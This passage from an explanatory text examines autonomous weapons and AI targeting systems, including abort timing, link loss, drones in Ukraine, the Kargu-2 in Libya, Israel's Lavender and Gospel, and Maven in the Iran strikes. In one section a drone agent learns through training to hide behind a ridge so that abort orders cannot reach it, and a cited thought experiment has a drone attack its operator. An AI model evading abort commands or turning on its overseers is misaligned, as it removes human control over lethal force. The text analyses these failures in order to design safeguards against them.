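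$$0.953 \times 0.95 \times (1-q)B \;-\; 0.047 \times 0.03 \times 19B \;\approx\; 0.91(1-q)B - 0.03B$$

If there is no risk of losing the launcher, waiting is worth about $0.88B$, some 13 times the value of attacking now. Waiting is better until $q$ reaches about 90%. An attack that meets the threshold is therefore better than never attacking, but it may still be worse than waiting.

The answer depends on the stakes. If the launcher is aimed at a crowded barracks, $C$ might be only three times $B$. Attacking at once is then worth about $0.81B$, and a 10% chance that the launcher fires first is enough to justify not waiting. A system that uses one fixed waiting time for every target will attack some too soon and others too late.

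Estimates of $q$ are likely to be poor, and people under threat have reason to set them high. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado would probably have seen the software correct itself if they had waited, but they thought they were about to be hit. An uncrewed vehicle can in principle wait longer, because nobody on board dies if it is hit. That advantage disappears if losing the machine counts as much as losing a crew in its orders or training reward.

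### How a decision goes stale

Time also affects people who have nothing to do with the target. Suppose civilians enter an empty area at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per minute. The chance that at least one has arrived after $t$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

At a rate of 0.02 per minute, the chance that the place has changed is 4% after two minutes, 45% after 30 and 91% by eight o'clock, two hours after the six o'clock launch. By then the commander's check is probably out of date, even if it was faultless when made.

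A larger area has the same effect as a longer wait. If the rate of 0.02 applies to one square kilometre, ten square kilometres have a rate of 0.2, and the chance after two minutes rises to 33%. The ICRC also says that changes become more likely as the area, the duration and the pace of events increase. Real arrivals are less regular than the model assumes; for example, a road may stay empty for an hour and then fill with refugees.

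A target can also lose its military status. The ICRC's examples of objects that are military only for a time include a hotel where troops are staying and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Once the troops leave, the hotel becomes a civilian object again, even though it looks the same.

If someone checks the area every two minutes and would notice any arrival, the chance that a civilian has come in unseen returns to zero at each check and never rises above 4%. This is why the ICRC holds that attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Instructions given beforehand are not enough on their own.

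### Calling off an attack

The duty of precaution continues after launch, so attackers who learn that a strike would be unlawful must call it off if that is feasible. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, with both humanitarian and military considerations taken into account.

The ICRC rejects the argument, which a manufacturer might make, that nobody can feasibly stop a weapon that acts faster than a person can react. If the attacker could have used a weapon that allowed someone to intervene, or that left time to warn civilians, the duty of precaution may have required using it. Given a choice between two autonomous weapons, the duty may require the one that a person can deactivate quickly. Having an abort function is not enough to meet the duty, because someone must also be watching and able to use it.

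An abort works only if the order arrives early enough for the munition to steer away. Imagine a munition that dives 1,000 metres at 50 metres per second, reaching its target in 20 seconds. The supervisor needs eight seconds to notice a child near the vehicle and four to decide and send the order. The radio link adds a second, and the munition needs three more to steer clear. That makes 16 seconds, so the abort can save only a child who appears in the first four seconds of the dive. The analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd in drone video would have been far too late. Designers can allow more time for an abort by slowing the approach or giving the munition a safe place to steer towards, but every weapon has a point after which an abort order has no effect.

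### When the order cannot get through

Jamming, hills and broken antennas can all cut the link between a weapon and its supervisor. Whether the weapon can still attack depends on the level of human control, of which Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) list five. At the third level, a program selects a target but cannot attack without a human's approval, so no attack happens if the supervisor is silent. At the fourth, the program selects and engages targets itself, and the attack continues unless a human overrides or aborts it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the first two levels, in which a human chooses every target, the default.

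Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attacks ought to be cancelled, and that 30% of the weapons lose their link, whether or not their attack is a good one. Under a veto policy, silence means "continue", so 15 wrong strikes go ahead. Requiring approval prevents those 15 but also stops 285 good ones, because silence then means "stop". The two policies are equally good when $C$ is 19 times $B$, because an attack with a 95% chance of being right then exactly meets the bar.

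Once the link is lost, the weapon receives no updates, and the last confirmation of its attack gets older. If any civilian arrival would make the strike wrong and nothing else could, then at an arrival rate of 0.02 per minute the chance of a wrong strike reaches the 5% margin in about two and a half minutes. A sensible default is therefore for permission to expire, so that a weapon may finish an attack that someone confirmed a few seconds ago but must break off one that nobody has confirmed for several minutes.

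A serious military objection to having drones go home when they lose contact is that an enemy can then defend itself with a jammer. According to a UN panel report in the ICRC's casebook, some armed forces have already chosen the opposite default: loitering munitions in Libya in 2020 were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity". An army that makes this choice can't abort an attack once contact is lost, so it has to be much stricter about what it attacks and where.

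A weapon also needs a safe way to break off. A drone can circle, return, land or destroy itself, and any of these may be dangerous in the wrong place. For weapons that their users cannot monitor and stop, the ICRC calls for an effective mechanism that destroys or neutralises them, with self-deactivation as a backup. A 1907 convention on naval contact mines already required the mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

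### Why an abort order must not cost the system anything

Training can make an abort command less reliable even when the link to the operator works. In Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment, a drone attacked its operator because the operator's vetoes kept it from scoring points. A less dramatic failure of the same kind seems more likely to go unnoticed.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a completed strike and nothing for a cancelled one, and that supervisors in the simulator cancel 20% of attacks. If it flies straight to the target, it earns an average of 8 points. If it flies behind a ridge, it uses extra fuel, which loses it a point, but the ridge blocks most radio messages, so supervisors manage to cancel only 5% of attacks. It then earns an average of $0.95 \times 10 - 1 = 8.5$ points, so training will favour the ridge. Nobody has programmed the agent to avoid orders, and an engineer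 watching it fly might think it was only making clever use of terrain.

One remedy is to give the agent the same 10 points for obeying an abort as for completing the strike. The direct route then earns 10 points and the ridge route 9. If the reward for an abort is too low, the agent still has an incentive to hide. But if it were 12 points, the agent would benefit from provoking an abort, perhaps by flying towards a crowd.

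It is safer to have a separate, simple program, instead of the learned policy, receive the order to break off. That program can disable the warhead regardless of what the policy would have done next. This protects people only if the order arrives, so the designers also need a rule that permission to attack expires when the link is lost. Flying behind the ridge then no longer has an advantage, because losing contact also ends the attack.

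Another danger is that the system changes its own task after launch. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record a narrower reading of the corresponding paragraph in the later text, saying that it does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Taking cover behind a ridge could count as self-protection, even if the drone could then no longer receive an abort command.

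### Limits on targets, area, time and number of strikes

If a person can't judge each strike, an army can still limit which strikes are possible. The draft that states were negotiating in September lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep such restrictions. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a conference in November agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, so the legal force of these limits is unsettled.

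Restricting the **type of target** limits identification errors, including those that arise when an object's status changes. Warships, tanks and military radars are military by nature and will usually still be military when the weapon arrives. A weapon set to attack the kind of utility truck an enemy has borrowed could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC adds that activating a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. Earlier drafts restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, but this restriction had been removed by July 2026. The ICRC asked for it to be restored, though it would not protect a person standing beside a targeted tank.

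Limiting how long a weapon can search limits how outdated the information behind an attack can become. In the example with an arrival rate of 0.02 per minute, a weapon that shuts down after ten minutes faces at most an 18% chance that a civilian has arrived, against 91% for one that searches for two hours. Limiting the search area lowers the arrival rate and also limits the number of harmless objects that the recogniser could mislabel. Suppose there are five harmless vehicles per square kilometre, and the weapon attacks any vehicle flagged as a target on two independent looks. Over 100 square kilometres it will examine 500 harmless vehicles and, at a false positive rate of 3% per look, wrongly attack 0.45 of them on average. If snow raises the false positive rate to 30%, the average rises to 45 over the whole area and 4.5 over a tenth of it.

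Those figures still depend on an error rate that nobody may know on the day, whereas a limit on the **number of engagements** works whatever the error rate is. With a cap of three, the weapon makes at most three wrong strikes, even if the recogniser misidentifies every vehicle in the valley. The cap is the best protection against errors that repeat, such as those caused by snow or by a decoy the enemy has copied many times. However, it does not limit how many people each strike kills, and it has to apply to the whole operation, because under a cap of one strike per weapon, 200 munitions can still make 200 wrong strikes.

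States have combined such limits before. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons that meet several conditions, including that they carry fewer than ten explosive submunitions and that each submunition is designed to engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. A 1996 protocol on landmines required fencing, monitoring and restrictions on how long mines stayed active, but most states soon decided that these limits did not protect civilians well enough. In 1997 they banned mines that a person sets off, while mines designed for vehicles remained legal. The ICRC wants to divide autonomous weapons in the same way, banning those that target people and strictly limiting the rest.

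## Drones that complete an attack without an operator

A supervisor needs a radio link to call off a strike, and jamming is usually strongest just before impact. Both armies in Ukraine have responded by letting onboard software fly the last stretch, and some of their drones now appear to select targets as well. Reports tend to call all of these drones autonomous, although a person still picks the target for many of them.

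### Why the link fails near the target

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by radio while watching the picture from its camera. A jammer drowns the pilot's commands in noise. Both signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if the drone is $d_p$ from the pilot and $d_j$ from the jammer, the ratio of noise to command signal is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_j}{P_p}\left(\frac{d_p}{d_j}\right)^2$$

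where $P_j$ and $P_p$ are the powers of the two transmitters. Suppose a tank carries a jammer and the pilot sits 10 km away. Halfway there, the drone is equally far from both. With 500 metres to go, it is 9.5 km from the pilot and 0.5 km from the jammer, and the noise is 361 times as strong relative to the commands as it was at the halfway point. The drone is also descending, so hills and buildings may block the pilot's signal. At 25 metres per second the rest of the flight takes 20 seconds, and a drone that can steer itself for that long can do without the link.

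The website Trench Art dates the first large-scale use of such guidance on FPV drones to 2025, and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Pilots can also avoid jamming by steering through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade told Euromaidan Press that he expected cables to become more common. His unit had tested AI targeting and found it "still raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly. But a cable is impractical for a drone that flies 200 km, and cable-guided drones still need pilots, who have become prime targets.

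### Three kinds of drone that reports confuse

- With a **target lock**, an operator picks out a target on the screen and software keeps the drone heading for it.
- In an **area search**, an operator sends the drone to a place, where software looks for any object of a given class and attacks one that it finds.
- With **target sharing**, software divides the targets among a group of drones.

Only the target lock leaves the choice of a particular object to a person. Some reports also describe drones as autonomous because they navigate without satellites. Ukraine's defence ministry describes drones that compare the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). Navigating this way does not involve choosing a target, and Tomahawk cruise missiles did something similar in the 1980s.

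These drones are hard to tell apart from the outside. A drone with a camera and a computer that can follow a marked vehicle might need only new software to look for vehicles itself.

### Target locks

The LITAVR, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts other drones, has a typical target lock. According to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* (2026), the system highlights a target up to 2 km away, the operator confirms it by eye and presses a button, and the interceptor flies itself to the target. The operator can still control the thrust and detonate the drone. Adding the guidance system did not change the drone's price, so cost is unlikely to limit the system's spread.

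A tracker can switch from the marked vehicle to a similar one or to a patch of smoke, and nobody can correct the error once the drone has lost its link to the operator.

The most widely quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank. As Breaking Defense (2025) reported, she counted about 10,000 Ukrainian drones with an autonomous final approach, some 0.5% of the total, and cautioned that the real number might be much higher. She estimated that the military aimed for at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, to have AI guidance. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* adds that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves.

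Breaking Defense also reported that the guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones. A fourfold improvement is possible only if ordinary drones hit no more than 25% of the time, so the figure partly reflects how badly jamming and other problems had affected them. It also measures only whether drones reach their targets, not whether those targets were the right ones. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* relays a Reuters account of a pilot with the call sign Mex, who hit "what appeared to be a Russian tank" some 20 km away and said he could not have reached it without the guidance.

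### Drones that search for themselves

The Hornet, an American loitering munition, may be the first drone to search for targets on a large scale. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Both claims come from an unnamed defence source, so readers cannot tell whether the source has an interest in sales. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded the maker, Perennial Autonomy, under another name. A US Marine Corps exercise in California in July 2026 also included a Hornet launch.

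Analysts disagree about how much the Hornet does by itself. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) that its guidance lets it "independently select its target". RSIS (2026), from a Singapore research institute, says only that such drones home in "semi-autonomously". In November 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said that drones able to strike targets independently had been deployed in a few cases, but not widely. That statement was already out of date if the Hornets can search for their own targets, but it may still be right if they can only home in on targets that operators have chosen.

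Public strike counts are not enough to establish how well the Hornets work. RSIS cites analysts' assessment that drones of this range struck Russian logistics vehicles 130 times in May 2026. The very low hit rate obtained by dividing that figure by the number of Hornets fired would be unreliable, because the two figures cover different months and areas, and the 130 excludes other kinds of target.

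Schmidt's companies also make the smaller Bumblebee. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, who use it, said in March 2026 that its software can pick out a target from a stored database, lock on and attack with or without a pilot. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports this in the introduction to an interview with the communications director of The Fourth Law. The headline quotes him as saying that the technology can no longer be stopped, but his company sells drone guidance and so has a commercial interest in that claim.

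*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, states as fact that Russian drones and missiles can keep homing in on a target after losing their link. It cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that some of them also search for and select their own targets. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Russia had begun adding AI to its ordinary Molniya drones and that the long-range Shahed would follow.

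### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts said that its software then selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

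The drones of this type that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Officials said the unencrypted memory held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. The reporters photographed the computers in two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out, however, that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

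This is strong evidence that Russia is testing drones that no person steers. The claim that the drones choose their targets depends much more on the officials' description of the code, and those officials work for a country at war with Russia. A drone that carried a stored picture of one particular propane tank would be much closer to an old cruise missile than a drone trained to attack any propane tank would be.

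The drone hit a wall on its way to the gas station and exploded, so even if the officials are right, the software did not select the people who died. Humans had chosen the site. If it was civilian, as local air defence officials say of Russia's test targets, better recognition of propane tanks would not have made the attack lawful.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were also testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

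An earlier test may have killed soldiers. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described an attack near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that ten drones cut their links and used onboard AI to search for targets. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and the only named witness is Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes drones. Other weapons were also killing soldiers in this heavily contested area, so the soldiers found could have been killed by something else.

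### Groups that divide up targets

Six drones that each pick one of six tanks at random will hit, on average, only

$$6\left(1-\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^6\right) \approx 4$$

different tanks, even if none of them misses. The result could be much worse with identical recognisers, since all six might give the same tank the highest score. Drones that share targets avoid this by telling each other what they have found and which target each one is taking.

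Drones need radio links to cooperate, and a jammer can attack those links as well as the link to an operator. Jamming therefore encourages armies to make each drone independent but makes it harder for the drones to cooperate. Planners can avoid the need for links between drones by giving each one its own sector before launch, but the group then cannot adjust if all the tanks are in one sector.

Reports often use the word "swarm" for drones that merely fly together. The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was in a group of about six, but none of them transmitted radio signals, so they were very unlikely to be dividing up targets by radio in flight. Small Wars Journal calls the ten drones at Chasiv Yar a small swarm without describing any coordination between them.

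### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. In 2021 many news outlets reported that it might have been the first autonomous weapon to attack people. They based this on a short passage by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) about the fighting around Tripoli in 2020, when Turkey supported the government against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2. It described the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack without a data link, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

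Because of the word "or", the sentence does not specify which weapon hit which target, and it would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft had made every successful strike. The passage also does not specify whether anyone was killed, as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted. The "significant casualties" mentioned in the following paragraph are losses of Haftar's air-defence systems.

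A munition that needs no data link may still be attacking a target that an operator chose before the link was cut. "Find" suggests that the munition searches, but the Panel was describing how the weapons were programmed, not reconstructing a particular strike. It was discussing the arms embargo, which Turkey would have broken by delivering the weapon, whatever mode it flew in. The Panel drew on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analysis and social media commentary for this part of its report.

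KPBS (2021) reported that people can operate the Kargu-2 manually or let it fly autonomously, so finding one in Libya does not show which mode it was in. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reported that the maker, STM, had advertised software that classifies objects in order to select and engage them. After the UN report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, 2021). STM's statements do not resolve the question, because it had reason to exaggerate the capability in its advertising and play it down afterwards.

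### What would count as proof

To show that a strike was autonomous, investigators have to establish that software selected the target, that no person had already selected it, and that the munition involved was the one that caused the harm. Most of the available evidence shows only part of this.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the strike | What the drone hit | Whether a pilot, a target lock or an area search produced the dive |
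| No antenna and no cable | Nobody steered the drone in flight | Whether it flew to fixed coordinates or a stored image |
| An onboard computer | The drone could process images | Whether it used them only to navigate |
| A recogniser and a list of target classes | The drone could search for targets | Whether it did so in this strike |
| An authentic log of commands, detections and the selected target | Who or what made the selection | Whether the target was lawful |

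The Zaporizhzhia case rests on the lack of antennas, the onboard computers and the code with its target classes, none of which shows what the software did on 6 July. The public evidence comes largely from other drones of the same type. Finding such evidence takes luck, because a munition that works destroys much of it. Beskrestnov noted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) that one intercepted Molniya also had a separate circuit that would blow it up if someone opened the top cover.

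A drone without a link sends no data back, so its owner may have no video of the last minutes. The owner still has the mission file, the software version and, for a drone that began its flight under control, a record of the last command. These records could show whether a person had marked a target before the drone lost its link, but an army has little reason to publish them after a strike that killed the wrong people.

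## AI systems that propose targets to commanders

Much of the AI that armies use for targeting runs at headquarters, in decision-support systems that propose people, buildings or vehicles to attack. Because a person approves or rejects each proposal, these systems fall outside the definitions of an autonomous weapon. They can still strongly affect who dies, since the person approving a strike may see little beyond what the software has selected.

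The most detailed public account of such a system is Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It draws on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and had used AI to generate targets.

### From surveillance records to a ranked list

A system that ranks people works roughly as follows:

1. An army collects phone records, messages, social media connections, photographs and drone footage.
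2. Software links these records to people and addresses, so that a phone leads to a name and the name to a house.
3. A model compares each person with known members of an armed group and gives the person a score.
4. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a candidate.
5. Staff or software add a location, a suitable weapon and an estimate of how many civilians the attack would kill. Together these make up a target file.
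6. An analyst checks the file, a commander approves or rejects it, and the air force receives the approved ones.

The third step depends on which characteristics the model treats as suspicious. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites examples from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, including sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Repeated changes of phone or address might be a useful signal in peacetime, but civilians also make them in a war that drives most of the population from their homes, so a model trained on earlier data will score those civilians too high.

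Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses **positive-unlabelled learning**. The training data consist of known militants and a much larger group of people whose status nobody has established. The model learns $g(x)$, the chance that a person with characteristics $x$ is already on the list of known militants. In the standard version of the method, engineers then divide by $c$, the share of all militants who are on that list:

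$$P(\text{militant} \mid x) = \frac{g(x)}{c}$$

Suppose the army knows a quarter of all militants, and 10% of the people with a certain pattern of phone contacts are on its list. The formula gives everyone with that pattern a 40% chance of being a militant. But it assumes the known militants are a random quarter of the total. If the army already knows half of the militants with that pattern, the true figure is 20%. A senior officer told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the people on its list were probably not typical of those it wanted to find. It is not publicly known which version of the method Israel's engineers used.

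### Lavender

The Israeli military disputes nearly everything the six officers said. In its response to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one.

| | Officers quoted by Abraham | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
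| People marked | As many as 37,000 | No list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Check on a junior target | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was a man | An independent examination by an analyst |
| Permitted civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior operative, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander | An individual assessment for every target |

According to the officers, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. At that precision, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 who were not.

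The real number may have been higher, because precision changes with the threshold. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days with too few targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that 37,000 was the peak. At the time, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had found all of them, they would have made up at most 81% of a list of 37,000. This limit is rough, because Lavender also marked members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, but it suggests that the list at its longest was less accurate than the sample.

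The error rate also depends on who counts as an operative. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers. If so, the model would have learned to classify civilians with similar phone habits as militants.

This may have been a good classifier by the usual standards of machine learning. Gaza had 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 wrongly marked people would be a false positive rate of about 0.16%. Even that rate produced thousands of errors because militants were such a small share of the population.

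At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 people in about 206 hours. At an hour each, the review would take 37,000 hours, or 37 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. A more serious check was therefore feasible, though slow. One officer who defended the practice said that a junior militant was not worth that time, and that the army was willing to accept the errors. Checking the target's sex, usually by listening to a voice, could not show that Lavender had marked a man by mistake.

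More errors could occur between listing a target and bombing him. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the phones of people on the list and alerted officers when those people entered their family homes. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. If 90% of targets are correctly identified and, independently, 90% are carrying their own phones, both are true of only 81%.

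Estimates of how many civilians an attack would kill could also be wrong. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake, with population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. The organisation could not establish for certain what the data were for. By late November 2023 the war had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza, many of whom were sheltering with others. If a file listed a family of six in a house that held 18 people, an attack that killed everyone inside could exceed a limit of 15 civilian deaths even though the estimate had been within it.

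The permitted number also changed from week to week. According to B., it fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult when whole families were at home, and then the army raised it again. A fixed allowance conflicts with the rule of proportionality. The IDF says it does not assess strikes by category.

### The Gospel and the demand for targets

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings, rather than people, as targets. The Israeli military has discussed the system openly. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson said the system produces targets "at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official said it allowed precise strikes with minimal harm to non-combatants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 its new AI-based targeting unit generated 100 a day.

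According to the army's own figures, it struck between 5,266 and 6,231 targets during the 51 days of the 2014 war, at most about 122 a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, it struck 15,000, about 429 a day. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars, the air force had run out of targets with military value when it struck 100 to 200 a day. One source in the new unit said its staff had no time to examine a target in depth, because "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

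Demand for more targets also came from Israel's prime minister. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and learned that the army did not have that many approved targets.

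Ben Daniel argues that the leaders' intent came first and AI supplied the means. The officers' testimony largely supports this. People chose to mark junior operatives, to strike them at home, to use unguided bombs on them and to accept the civilian deaths. In the first five days, 1,329 of 2,687 targets were "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which sources said the army attacked mainly to put pressure on civilians. Making Lavender perfectly accurate would not have changed these policies. But without software that could produce thousands of names and addresses, the army would have had far fewer homes to bomb.

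### What later inquiry has added

The denial that Israel has any such AI system is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave in 2023. He described software that learns from lists of known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and chose the threshold for attack. He also said that "people of flesh and blood" make the decisions. A database that analysts use to look people up can also assign each person a score.

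Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that both sides describe a person coming in after software has gathered the data, but they differ on whether that person analysed anything. Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges. It still judges that the evidence points to the tools being used more for speed than for accuracy.

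In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony. Its makers say on the film's website (NAZA Documentary, 2026) that 24 Israeli intelligence officers describe in the film how the army approved civilian deaths. The directors' own account, *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), calls the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. The film has many more witnesses than the earlier six, but the same journalist worked on both projects and some of the officers may be the same. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reported that Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it.

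In *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, Grobman (2026) makes the more specific objection that intelligence officers see only part of the process. Their scores and damage estimates were inputs to decisions that others took. This is a fair point about what the witnesses could know, but it would be stronger if the army published what commanders did with those inputs, such as how many of Lavender's proposals they rejected.

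Lawyers have also asked whether better review would have been enough. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis that finds that Lavender itself violates the law of war. Human Rights Watch makes the related argument that the law presumes a person is a civilian, but a program that scores a whole population for suspicion can create the opposite presumption about anyone whose data resemble a militant's.

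### Maven Smart System and the strikes on Iran

The American system starts mostly from objects. Project Maven's recognisers label vehicles and buildings in images, and Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, puts those detections on one map with radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a detected target, uses time, distance and fuel to compare the weapons that could reach it, and orders the strike in the same program.

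The system saves time. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using the system matched the output of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If Cukor is right, analysts who no longer had to gather any data would be about 33 times as productive. The exercises imply a factor of 100, so analysis must also have become about three times as fast. Both numbers are rough and come from different teams. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour, but it gives evidence only for the speed.

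Much of the press attributed the 1,000 strikes on the first day of the war on Iran to Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, but officials confirmed less. Central Command credited only AI tools in general. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI. CSIS says Anthropic's models had powered the Maven Smart System's language functions up to then.

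The claim that Claude helped to choose targets comes from newspapers. According to OODA Loop, the Washington Post based its report on three people familiar with the system. The Post reported, according to The Decoder, that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian reported that it also gave advice on weapons and legal reasoning. These accounts describe Maven and Claude working together but do not specify which did what. Recognisers and maps could have supplied the coordinates while Claude summarised reports and helped with the ranking.

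Armed forces usually prepare lists of fixed targets, such as air bases, long before a war, so a strike rate of 1,000 a day does not show that software found 1,000 targets in a day. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* concludes that the operation in Iran was new in its scale and pace, not in its use of AI for targeting.

Ground News' *US Military's AI-Powered System Struck 6,000 Targets in Iran* relays eyewitness and open-source reports that an attack on the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school killed at least 165 people, most of them girls aged seven to 12. We cannot tell from the deaths alone whether Maven proposed the school, a planner took it from an old list, or a weapon missed a different target. To find out, investigators would need the target file, a record of who changed or approved it, the dates of the images and reports behind it, and the software's output at the time. If the file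 listed the building as military because of an old record, faster software would have carried the mistake through more quickly.

### What a language model adds

If a recogniser marks 5,000 vehicles in a week of satellite images, an analyst can ask a language model in ordinary words which of them gathered near a certain bridge and what intercepted messages said about it. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. An unnamed official told her that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, these gains would cut an hour's work to 72 seconds.

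Language models also make errors that recognisers do not. They sometimes state things that their sources do not support, in the same fluent prose as everything else. Suppose a target summary contains ten factual claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the summary contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

Among 1,000 such summaries, about 96 would contain a mistake. Some mistakes would be harmless, such as a misspelt street name, but others might concern the date on which soldiers left a building. A reader cannot find them from the summary alone and has to check the original reports, which uses up some of the time saved.

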